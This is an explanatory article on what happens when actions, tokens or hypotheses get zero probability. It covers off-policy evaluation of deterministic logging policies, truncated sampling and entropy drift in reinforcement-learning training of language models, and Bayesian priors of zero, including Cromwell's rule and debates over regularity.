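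When rewards are zero or more, the error has the opposite sign. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) considers a deterministic target policy and a deterministic logging policy. The importance weight is 1 where the two policies choose the same action and 0 where they don't, so the estimate for the target policy can never exceed the logging policy's average reward, even when the target policy is better.

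A common variant, the self-normalised estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. In the example this gives 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, which is A's click rate. Using it means assuming that unsupported actions do as well as supported ones. The average weight is still a useful warning, because Sachdeva and colleagues prove that its expected value is one minus the unsupported share of the target policy's choices. Here the average weight is 0.5, so the records cover only half of those choices.

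No other formula would solve the problem, because the records would be the same if B's click rate were 10% and the true value were 0.2. The owner could only report a range, here 0.15 to 0.65, as with the bounds on treatment effects.

### What small probabilities cost

Suppose the site shows B on 1% of visits. Each showing of B then has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each showing of A a weight of about 0.505. The expected estimate is now 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.6, the correct value. But in 10,000 visits, three quarters of that comes from about 90 clicks on B, and each click more or less changes the estimate by 0.005.

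| Probability of B in the records | Weight of each showing of B | Expected estimate | Standard error with 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.60 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.60 | 0.047 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.474 |
| 0 | none | 0.15 | 0.002 |

The standard error grows as B becomes rarer, then drops sharply when B disappears, so the estimate with the smallest standard error is the wrong one. Self-normalising helps when B is rare but present. At 1%, it reduces the standard error from 0.047 to about 0.021.

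The effective sample size, which is the number of records divided by the average squared weight, roughly measures the loss. With B at 1%, 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 396. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes a program with 20 possible actions that explores uniformly on 10% of requests, so each exploratory action has a probability of 0.1/20 = 0.005. If a new policy agrees with the old one on half of the requests and picks an arbitrary other action on the rest, half of its choices have a weight of 200, and the effective sample size is 1% of the number of records. The paper recommends randomising among plausible alternatives instead of among all actions equally.

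Concentrating exploration on promising actions loses fewer clicks but narrows the range of policies that the records can evaluate. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* compared exploration methods and found that the more efficient ones, which explore this way, gave poor estimates of a different policy afterwards, while uniform exploration gave better ones. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats the choice of logging policy as a trade-off between covering many actions and giving users a good experience during data collection.

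The effective sample size falls much faster when a policy makes several decisions in a row, because the importance weights multiply along with the probabilities. If the website makes the same 1% draw independently at each of two steps, the 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 16. With three steps, it is less than one.

Better weighting cannot always avoid this. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs two environments, one in which the target policy earns 0 and one in which it earns 1. Each record has a small probability p of revealing which environment produced it, and p shrinks as the sequences get longer. All other records look the same in both environments. After n records, even the best possible method picks the wrong environment with probability ½(1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the error probability after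 100,000 records is still 45%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Three repairs for missing support

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to learn a policy when some actions have no support.

Restricting the actions means removing B from the target policy and rescaling the remaining probabilities. The coin-flip policy becomes "always show A", and the records give the correct value for that policy, 0.3. But a policy learned this way can never show B, however good B is. The program also has to recompute the old policy's probabilities for each new visitor, and those of every earlier policy if the site retrains repeatedly.

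Extrapolating the rewards keeps B and uses a predicted reward for it. If a regression on the items' features predicts a click rate of 0.8 for B, the estimate becomes 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The remaining error is the unsupported share times the error in the prediction, here 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Doubly robust estimators, which start from a model of the rewards and correct it with weighted records, extrapolate this way automatically.

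Restricting the policies permits B but limits the share of unsupported choices. With a limit of 10%, the owner could consider a policy that shows B on a tenth of visits. The inverse-propensity estimate for that policy is 0.27 and its true value is 0.36, so the error is 0.09 instead of 0.45. The learning program can enforce the limit by keeping the average weight close to one, which requires only the recorded probabilities.

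To test these repairs, Sachdeva and colleagues used image-classification and credit-card data and set every logging probability below 1% to zero, much as language models often drop unlikely tokens. Restricting the actions did poorly, probably because it removed many of the best ones. Restricting the policies and the doubly robust method did well on both datasets. When the researchers withheld input features from the reward model to make it less accurate, the doubly robust method got worse, while restricting the policies was unaffected because it uses no such model. On the image data, policies learned under the restriction chose correctly about 88% of the time with 43% of actions unsupported, and about 85% with 81% unsupported. (The paper's caption calls these figures error rates, but they are highest for the selection method that knows the true answers.)

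A fully deterministic logging policy supports only one action in each context, so restricting the actions returns the old policy. Restricting the policies allows a few departures from the old one, but the records contain no evidence of how those would turn out. Extrapolation can estimate the outcome of an action in contexts where nobody tried it, but only if the model is right about those contexts. Newer methods therefore rely on variation that does not come from the policy.

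### Borrowing from similar cases

Older versions of a policy may provide the variation in actions that a single deterministic version lacks. If a site always showed A in some weeks and always showed B in others, an analyst can treat the combined records as if one random policy had produced them, provided that the visitors were similar throughout.

An analyst with records from a single fixed policy can compare people on either side of its decision boundary. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extends regression discontinuity designs to many actions and contexts. For each person, the method computes how often the logging policy would choose each action for people with slightly different characteristics. Near a boundary, two actions each have a positive share, and comparing the people who received them shows the difference in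 reward even though the policy never randomizes.

Evaluating an arbitrary policy with this method also requires assuming that the difference in reward between two actions is the same for everyone. Without this assumption, the estimate holds only for people at the boundary. In a simulation with 50,000 records from a frozen upper-confidence-bound policy, the method's typical error was about 0.055, compared with 0.342 for a linear regression. But the simulated rewards satisfied the constant-difference assumption, and the regression used the wrong functional form for the contexts.

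Narita and colleagues also applied the method to coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace. The company recommended a coupon for the 80% of eligible customers with the highest predicted response. These customers spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending, apparently because theSELECTION favoured people who were unlikely to buy anyway. Near the cut-off, a recommendation raised spending by an estimated 35% to 92% of the average, depending on the width of the band around it. The estimate from the narrowest band had a standard error of 59 percentage points. The results support lowering the cut-off a little, but they support sending coupons to everyone only if the remaining customers would respond in the same way.

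If an organisation's policy never chose an action, other organisations' records may still include it. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2025) combines records from several domains, such as hospitals or countries. It groups similar domains and uses the group's average logging policy in the denominator of the weights. A treatment that one hospital never gives then has a positive probability if another hospital in the group sometimes gives it. A regression model corrects for differences between the hospitals. The estimate is unbiased if the model gets these differences right for every kind of patient and treatment, which Natsubori and colleagues do not expect in practice.

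They tested the method on data from a video app, with ten simulated domains. Its bias stayed small even when the logging policy was deterministic for about 70% of users in the target domain, while the bias of methods that used only that domain's records grew. The domains differed in their user mix and logging policies, but any given user responded to a video the same way in every domain. This made borrowing data from other domains easier than it would be between hospitals whose patients respond differently for reasons missing from the records.

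*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) instead computes importance weights from earlier readings, such as a patient's blood pressure an hour ago. A doctor may always give a drug at a certain blood pressure, but patients who had the same blood pressure an hour ago may have diverged since, so some got the drug and others did not. The method requires that, for a given earlier reading and action, the reward model's error does not depend on the current reading. In simulations, the estimates stayed nearly unbiased as the share of people with a deterministic policy rose. A test on 16,043 intensive-care stays was less informative because all four methods compared gave a value of about 0.95.

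### Chance outside the policy

A deterministic policy's environment may still be partly random. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi et al., 2026) uses the randomness of clicks. A shop may always list its products in the same order for a given user, but which ones the user clicks depends partly on chance. The method weights each purchase by the probability of a click on that product under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. In one of the paper's examples, the old policy always lists a product third, where users click it 20% of the time. Under the new policy they would click it 48% of the time, so each recorded purchase of that product counts 2.4 times.

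This method requires that any product users might click under the new policy also had some chance of a click under the old one, and that the expected purchase after a click depends on the product and the user but not on the rest of the list. It also requires knowing how often users would click a product in a position where they have never seen it. Tanaka and colleagues estimate this with a neural network trained on the same records, which include other users with other lists, so the method still extrapolates, but about clicks instead of purchases.

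In the simulations, the new policy was always better than the old one. The standard estimators never detected this when logging was fully deterministic, while the click-based estimator was right most often. But each list contained all six products, so every product had a chance of a click. In a test with data from a video app, lists had room for only six of ten videos and both policies were deterministic. Some videos that the new policy would show had therefore never appeared under the old one, and the click-based estimate was noticeably biased, though less than the alternatives. The method would not help the website with one slot, because nobody can click item B if the site never shows it.

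In an ad auction, the ad with the highest score wins and the others have no chance of appearing, but the score an ad has to beat varies from auction to auction. Yeom and colleagues use this variation as their source of randomness. They divide the scores into narrow bands and estimate how often the best competing score falls in each one. They then replace an ad's propensity with the probability that the best competing score falls in the ad's own band, given that it does not fall in a lower one. They calculate this probability for the ad's old and new scores, and use the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight in a self-normalised estimator with a cap on large weights.

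The method was tested against a two-week trial of two click-prediction models at the South Korean internet company NAVER. It predicted the direction of the change in click rate correctly 92.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a simpler model of the competing scores. These percentages match 13 and 11 days out of 14, a difference of only two days. The typical error was about the same for both, at 1.197 and 1.187 percentage points. On a simulated benchmark, the new method's error was much smaller, 4.9 against 25.6. Both methods got every direction right there, but this was easy because all six alternative policies beat the old one.

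The model of competing scores leaves out the type of ad and the user's characteristics. If these also affect clicks, the weights can be wrong. The method also reweights only clicks on ads that won, so it provides no evidence about an ad that has never won an auction.

### Avoiding actions without evaluating them

Choosing a good policy does not always require an accurate estimate of every policy's value. Pessimistic methods score each policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the records, then choose the policy with the highest score. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) uses lower confidence bounds as the scores. Its guarantee depends on how well the records cover the best policy's actions, so poor coverage of other actions does less harm.

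Suppose the site has shown A 10,000 times, with 3,000 clicks, and B only twice, with a click each time. The 95% lower confidence limit is 0.29 for A and 0.22 for B, so a pessimist stays with A. If the site shows B a third time and gets another click, B's limit rises to 0.37 and the pessimist switches to B. If the site had never shown B, B's limit would be zero, however much data there was about A.

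Sachdeva and colleagues test a simple version of pessimism that gives every unsupported action the lowest possible reward. They note that this makes sense when the old policy avoided actions because they were bad, as a sensible policy would. If the lowest reward is zero, this gives the same result as the ordinary inverse-propensity estimate. The website's 0.15 is therefore a poor estimate of the coin-flip policy's value but a valid worst case. In their experiments, this version usually did worse than restricting the policies or extrapolating with a regression model, and it improved little with more data. They also object that nobody can tell from the records alone whether the old policy covered the best policy's actions.

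When the site has always shown A, a pessimist recommends keeping A, whether B's click rate is 10% or 90%. If the site follows that recommendation, it collects no records of B, so the same analysis a year later would give the same answer.

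## What happens when a language model is trained on samples that leave out unlikely tokens?

When a language model learns by trial and error from its own answers, the logging policy and the target policy are the same model. The records should therefore eventually contain everything the target policy might do, unless the software that generates the answers leaves out unlikely tokens, as it may do to keep the text sensible. Training on such answers changes the probabilities of the missing tokens without providing any evidence about them. Even if the software leaves nothing out, some correct answers are so improbable that they never appear during training.

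### Truncated sampling

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 entries. A softmax with a temperature of 1 turns the logits z into probabilities π, each proportional to $e^z$, and the sampling software draws the next token from them. Most tokens make no sense at any given point, and although each of these is very improbable, together they may have a probability of several per cent. Truncation removes them. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the shortest list of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one and give every other token a probability of exactly zero, so the sampler does not have full support on the vocabulary,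 although the model does.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. An answer's advantage is usually its reward minus the average reward of the group. If the sampler draws token a in an answer with advantage A, a training step with learning rate η changes the logits by

$$\Delta z = \eta A\,(e_a - \pi),$$

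where $e_a$ is one for token a and zero for all others. A positive advantage therefore raises the logit of the sampled token and lowers every other logit, in proportion to that token's current probability.

### Why importance weights do not help

Suppose the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first three add up to 0.95, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 drops token 4. Suppose also that every sample earns a reward of one, and that training uses this reward directly as the advantage. The rewards then favour no token over any other, and the logits should stay the same on average. With a learning rate of one, the expected change is

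$$\sum_a \mu_a\,(e_a - \pi) = \mu - \pi,$$

where μ is the sampler's distribution. This is zero if the sampler uses the model's own probabilities, but not if it truncates them.

| Token | Model | Sampler | Expected change in logit | With importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.526 | +0.026 | +0.025 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.316 | +0.016 | +0.015 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.158 | +0.008 | +0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.0475 |

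The importance weight, which is the model's probability divided by the sampler's, equals 0.95 for each of the three remaining tokens, so weighting only shrinks every change by 5%. Under exact sampling, which uses the model's own probabilities, the sampler draws one of these three tokens 95% of the time, and each draw lowers token 4's logit by 0.05. This contributes −0.0475 on average. The sampler draws token 4 the other 5% of the time, and each draw raises its logit by 0.95, which contributes +0.0475 on average and cancels the decrease. Truncation removes the draws of token 4, so the average change in its logit is −0.0475 even with the weights.

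Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove that no other weights on the sampled tokens would work either, unless they are all zero. They instead recommend renormalising, which means the learner computes each sampled token's probability within the list that the sampler kept. The change in the logits becomes $\eta A(e_a - \mu)$, which averages zero in the example, and token 4's logit doesn't change. Renormalising stops the spurious change, but the samples still can't show whether token 4 would have led to a better answer.

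### When entropy rises and when it falls

Entropy, $-\sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a$, measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability, and is zero for a deterministic policy. In the example, one training step in which every sample earns a reward of 1 lowers the entropy from 1.142 to 1.133. If every sample earned −1 instead, token 4 would gain probability and the entropy would rise to 1.152, even though token 4 was never sampled.

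The sign law of Wang and colleagues generalises this. A sampler is sharper than the model if the ratio of a token's probability under the sampler to its probability under the model never decreases as tokens become more probable. Top-k, top-p and low-temperature (below one) samplers are all sharper. Under a sharper sampler, adding the same positive amount to every advantage lowers the model's entropy, and adding a negative amount raises it. A flatter sampler, such as one with a temperature above one, reverses both effects. The law describes the average effect of small steps.

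When a model is trained on groups of answers, the average advantage per token can be positive or negative even though the advantages in each group add up to zero. This is because many training programs count every token equally, which gives long answers more weight. Suppose a group has one correct answer of 100 tokens and one wrong answer of 300. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, but the average over tokens is (50 − 150)/400 = −0.25. Wrong answers tend to be longer, partly because some reach the length limit before they finish. If a developer counts these unfinished answers as failures, the average advantage per token is usually negative. If the developer leaves them out of the update but still includes them in the group's average reward, it is usually positive.

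Wang and colleagues tested both rules on a 2-billion-parameter model. The table shows the change in entropy per training step, in thousandths of a nat (the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

| Sampling and training | Unfinished answers count as failures | Unfinished answers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated (top-k 20, then top-p 0.95) | +11.9 | −9.4 |
| Exact | −1.1 | −0.4 |
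| Truncated, with a renormalised learner | −0.7 | +0.1 |

With importance weights, 98% of the difference between the two rules remained. We would expect this from the worked example, because the sampler kept 99% of the probability on average, so the weights were close to one.

Drift that lowers entropy slows down over time, because the dropped tokens lose probability and the sampler and the model become more alike. Drift that raises entropy speeds up under top-k sampling, because the dropped tokens gain probability and the gap between the sampler and the model widens. In longer runs that counted unfinished answers as failures, the model's entropy rose from 0.3 to above 4 within 50 steps, and its accuracy on new problems fell from about 46% to zero. Runs with a renormalised learner reached about 69% after 100 steps.

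In a 9-billion-parameter model, ten steps of uncorrected training lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 75.3%, while ten steps with a renormalised learner raised it to 84.2%. Exact sampling raised it to 84.0%. All three runs started from a model already trained for 20 uncorrected steps, so part of the improvement may be recovery from earlier damage.

It is hard to tell how common the problem is. Wang and colleagues collected 123 technical reports and training recipes, then excluded 18 that they had looked up because the software truncates by default. Of the other 105, 50 do not disclose how they sampled, including most reports on large models. Of the remaining 55, seven (13%) had an uncorrected mismatch in training, five because of truncation and two because of temperature. The 13% rate therefore describes public recipes better than commercial training.

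### Differences between the sampling and training software

The sampler and the learner can also assign different probabilities to the same token without any truncation. One program, the inference engine, usually generates the answers, and another, the training engine, computes the updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the small differences that arise when both engines load the same weights but round numbers differently or add them in a different order. These differences can become large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, because a rounding error may change which parts the engine selects.

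Both engines still give every token a positive probability, so importance weights can correct the difference on average. But the weighted updates can have high variance, as with the website item that appears on one visit in 10,000. On one mixture-of-experts model, a few tokens had weights so large that the theoretical bound on the error of an exactly weighted update was more than twenty times the bound on the noise of an unweighted one. Yu and colleagues therefore cap the weights, which adds some bias but reduces the noise. The cap is lower for tokens to which the training engine gives a high probability.

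A mismatch also arises when model weights are stale. To save time, the inference engine may keep sampling from an old copy of the model while training updates the current one. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) compares staleness with rounding on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. When the sampler stored its weights at low precision, a small model reached 26% accuracy without a correction and 43% with importance weights, compared with 46.5% for a matched sampler. When the sampler used an old copy, importance weights brought accuracy to only 21%. The rounding difference stayed roughly constant during training, but staleness grew with every update. In a larger model, training with importance weights went wrong at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the number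 of samples. Loading the current weights into the sampler removes the mismatch from staleness, but a truncated sampler with current weights still never draws the dropped tokens.

### Answers that the starting model almost never gives

Without truncation, a softmax gives every token a positive probability, because $e^z$ is above zero for any finite logit. Every possible answer then has a positive probability too, equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities. But in practice, this product can be so small that no training run would draw enough samples to include the answer. For example, an answer of 100 tokens that each have a probability of 10% has a probability of $10^{-100}$.

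Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, accordingly define a model's empirical support as the correct answers whose probability exceeds a threshold ε, which depends on how many samples one can afford. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

After 8,192 failures in a row, we can be 95% confident that s is below about 0.037%, or one in 2,700, but it may still be above zero. Training usually draws far fewer samples per problem. Wang and colleagues used groups of eight in their experiments. At that size, a model that succeeds on one attempt in a thousand has a 0.8% chance per group of producing a correct answer for the program to reward.

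The current version of the paper, from October 2026, includes a theorem about support under an idealised form of training. In this setting, the trained policy must reach a required success rate and give probability zero to every answer that has probability zero under the starting model. The policy that does this while staying as close as possible to the starting model multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and lowers the probability of every wrong one. If one correct answer has a probability of 1% and another 0.01%, an update that raises the first to 50% raises the second to 0.5%. The exact support stays the same, but the second answer is now much easier to find.

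The theorem assumes that training cannot extend the exact support, so it does not show that this is true of real training. It also implies that training never makes a problem harder to solve, however many attempts are allowed, but Wu and colleagues found that real training can. They compared six trained language models, each with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to their starting models, allowing 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per question in the main benchmarks. The trained models still solved 93% to 99% of the questions that the starting models could solve, but each lost more questions than it gained. One model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 175 and gained 48.

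This table shows how the balance varies between puzzles for an earlier version of that model, or for its successor where the paper does not distinguish the two versions.

| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | Trained model, one attempt | Many attempts | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
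| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

In hard graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, training made the model much more likely to produce solutions that the starting model could already find within 2,048 attempts, but it added no new ones. On puzzles with 20 points, however, the trained model solved puzzles that the starting model had not solved in 4,096 attempts. In leg counting, which asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals, the trained model did better than the starting model when each had one attempt, but worse when each had 1,024.

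Some of the losses may be less serious than they look. A question that a model solves about once in 8,000 attempts may be solved in one test and not in the next, so even two identical models would show some losses and gains. Chance alone would make these about equal, though, and there were 175 losses and only 48 gains. The checking program may also check only the final answer, so a model that guesses widely can get the right number of legs by luck. Wu and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.95, so an answer requiring a dropped token could not appear however many attempts they allowed. If training made a useful token unlikely enough to be dropped, the trained model might still solve the question without truncation.

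### Where the alternatives disappear

A program can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle, which makes it possible to find where in an answer the loss occurs. For example, 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 both make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) group solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operator, so these two are in the same group because both start with "4 ×". They trained a model with 3 billion parameters and drew 320 answers to each of 150 puzzles at several stages of training. Between steps 50 and 275, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of all solutions that it found fell from 34% to 11%.

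Most of the change was in the opening, meaning the tokens before the first operation. In valid solutions, the probability of these tokens fell by a factor of about 90 per token, compared with 1.3 for the tokens that followed. When Zhou and Li supplied openings that the trained model rarely chose, its rate of completing a solution with the given opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model from step 50 reached 11.3% with the same openings. Training had therefore made the model better at finishing these solutions but much less likely to start them.

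Some lost solutions seem to be recoverable without new knowledge. Zhou and Li blended some of the trained network's later layers with their weights from step 50. This raised the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering single-attempt accuracy, although the share remained well below its level at step 50. Prompting the model to try other methods did not help.

### Protecting or widening the support

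*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training seldom restores a token once it has become rare. Rewarding a sampled token lowers the probability of all the others, and penalizing one mostly raises tokens that are already probable. In the four-token example, a step that penalizes token 1 raises token 2 from 30% to 43%, but token 4 only from 5% to 5.6%. As a token becomes rarer, the model also samples it less often, so training has fewer chances to reward it.

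A common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. This preserves alternatives but also discourages the model from becoming more confident in correct answers. Anchored Policy Optimization replaces the penalty with a weaker requirement. When an answer fails, the method lowers the probability of the sampled token and raises the total probability of the starting model's eight most likely tokens, excluding the sampled one. The model can divide that total among them in any way. On five mathematical benchmarks, the method improved single-attempt accuracy by up to 6% over training with the usual penalty, and restored 1.5% to 3.3% of the success over many attempts that ordinary training tends to lose.

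The choice of eight tokens is based on a test with 1,000 mathematics problems, in which the next token of a written solution was among the starting model's eight most likely tokens 97.47% of the time. About one token in 40 fell outside the top eight. If these misses were independent, only about 8% of 100-token solutions would consist entirely of top-eight tokens. Other wordings of the same solution may stay within the top eight, but the method doesn't help the model produce a solution that needs a token outside the top eight at some step.

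Supervised fine-tuning can supply such tokens, because it trains the model to imitate text from outside the model, which can include tokens the model would almost never draw. Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same starting model, using 256 attempts per question. On a set of 675 olympiad problems, the fine-tuned model solved 49 that the starting model had not solved and failed on 25 that it had. The model trained by reinforcement learning gained 25 and lost 61.

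## What happens to a Bayesian who gave the truth probability zero?

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays there, so more varied data does not help a learner that gave the truth probability zero. If the hypotheses can be put in a list, the learner can avoid this by giving each one a probability above zero at the start. But a learner that also chooses its own actions may still never collect the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

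### Zeros and ones in Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis H is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second measures how strongly the evidence E favours H. Six independent observations, each ten times as probable if H is true as if it is false, multiply the odds by a million.

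| Prior probability of H | After 3 observations | After 6 | After 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 99.99% | 99.99999% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each observation multiplies the odds on the truth by ten, an agent whose prior odds are a thousand times smaller needs only three more observations to reach the same posterior, but a prior of zero stays at zero however many observations the agent makes.

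The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving probability zero or one to anything except logical falsehoods and truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". It could be as small as one in a million, but if it were zero, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind.

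A hypothesis can also give a possible observation probability zero. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the two are equally probable at first. After 20 heads, the odds are about a million to one that it has two heads. But the two-headed hypothesis gives tails probability zero, so a single recorded tail rules it out permanently, even if the tail was a typing error. If the model allows for a 1% chance of recording any toss wrongly, the odds after 20 heads are about 860,000 to one, and a tail lowers them to about 17,000 to one. Allowing for error reduces the odds only slightly when all the records show heads, and it prevents one wrong record from outweighing all the others.

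If every hypothesis with a positive prior gives the observation probability zero, Bayes' theorem yields 0/0, so the learner's posterior is undefined. Game theorists have studied this case most closely, because a player can make a move that everyone had ruled out.

### The dispute over regularity

Philosophers call a probability function regular if it gives every possibility a positive probability. In 1980, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms argued that rationality requires regularity. Lewis wanted people to be able to update on anything that might happen, and the ratio formula for conditional probability only works for events with positive probability. Skyrms thought it dogmatic to be certain of something that could be false.

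*The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) gives another argument, based on betting. If you give a possible event probability zero, you should be willing to accept, for no payment, a bet that costs you £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. You could lose money on this bet but could not make any. This is weaker than the usual betting arguments for the laws of probability, in which an incoherent person loses money whatever happens.

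*An exposition of possibility and probability* (2022) notes that regularity is easy to satisfy for a finite or countable list of possibilities. It fails for uncountable sets, such as the points on a line, because they have too many members for each to have positive probability. Infinite sequences of coin tosses also form an uncountable set. The probability that a fair coin lands heads forever is at most 1/2, at most 1/4, at most 1/8 and so on, and no positive real number is small enough to meet all of these bounds.

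Lewis and Skyrms suggested using infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) shows how to use them to construct regular probabilities for an infinite set of outcomes. The construction starts with finite lists, on which each listed outcome can have a positive probability, and defines the infinite case by what holds on "almost all" of these lists. An outcome gets a positive probability if almost all lists include it.

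Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not help. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. The first toss lands heads with probability 1/2, independently of the rest, so x = y/2. But an infinite run of heads that starts with the second toss is physically the same kind of event as one that starts with the first, so x = y. Therefore x = x/2, which is true only if x is zero.

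A defender of regularity can deny that x equals y, because all heads from the first toss is a more demanding condition, but then physically similar events get different probabilities. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* finds the same conflict in bounded, countable sets of outcomes. One example is the set made by marking a point on a circle, then another one radian further round, and so on forever. Rotating this set by one radian moves each point to the next one's place and leaves the first place empty. The rotated set has the same shape but lacks one of the original points, so regularity makes it less probable. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) also reports Alexander Pruss's objection that infinitesimal probabilities contain more information than any plausible constraints determine. The construction from finite lists, for instance, requires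 a choice of what counts as "almost all".

Easwaran argued in 2014 that infinitesimals make distinctions that people's actual beliefs lack. He also thinks they are unnecessary, because the structure of a real-valued probability function already distinguishes possible events from impossible ones, even if both have probability zero. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives a counterexample to proposals by Easwaran, Hájek and Bruno de Finetti for ranking events this way, although the proposals do rank possible events above impossible ones. Hájek rejects regularity too. He proves that every probability assignment has uncountably many trouble spots, which are possibilities whose probability is zero, infinitesimal, vague or missing, so giving up zeros only replaces them with another kind of trouble spot.

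Infinitesimals would make little difference to a learner anyway. An ordinary observation multiplies the odds by an ordinary number, so infinitesimal odds remain infinitesimal even after a million observations. The standard way of updating also conflicts with regularity, since learning something for certain gives its alternatives probability zero. Richard Jeffrey's rule avoids this by letting evidence shift probabilities without making anything certain. Someone who glimpses a die in poor light and becomes 95% sure that it shows an odd number would give each odd number a probability of about 32% and each even number about 1.7%.

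### Learning a truth that had probability zero

Some learners who give the exact truth probability zero still predict well. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and a forecaster starts with a uniform distribution over all rates from 0 to 1. That distribution gives every single rate probability zero, including 0.3. But after 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecaster's probability of heads on the next toss is 301/1,002, or about 30.04%. The forecast is accurate because the rates near 0.3 together had positive probability, and their predictions are nearly the same as those of 0.3 itself.

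A forecaster who considers only rates from 0.5 to 1 has no such neighbours, so the forecasts approach 50% instead. One who is certain that the coin is fair never moves from 50%, despite giving every finite sequence of tosses a positive probability. Full support on the data does not help if the prior excludes every hypothesis near the truth.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 when two forecasters must come to agree about everything that is still to come. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, the theorem uses absolute continuity. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then with probability one under Q,

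$$\sup_D \big|\,Q(D \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) - P(D \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\big| \to 0,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are the observations so far and D ranges over all future events. If Q is the true process and P the learner's belief, the learner's forecasts become right about every event at once, however distant. The forecaster with the uniform prior does not achieve this. "The long-run share of heads is exactly 0.3" has probability one in truth and zero in the forecaster's belief, and it stays at zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for agreement this strong. Predicting the next toss requires less.

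The theorem does not ensure that Bayesians find the truth. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, under a Bayesian interpretation, the theorem describes only what a forecaster with belief Q expects to happen. For example, two forecasters who are certain that a biased coin is fair agree from the start, but both are wrong.

### A grain of truth

The condition is harder to meet when an agent has to predict another learner. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, each choosing the best strategy given their beliefs about the others. If each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning a positive probability for the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy.

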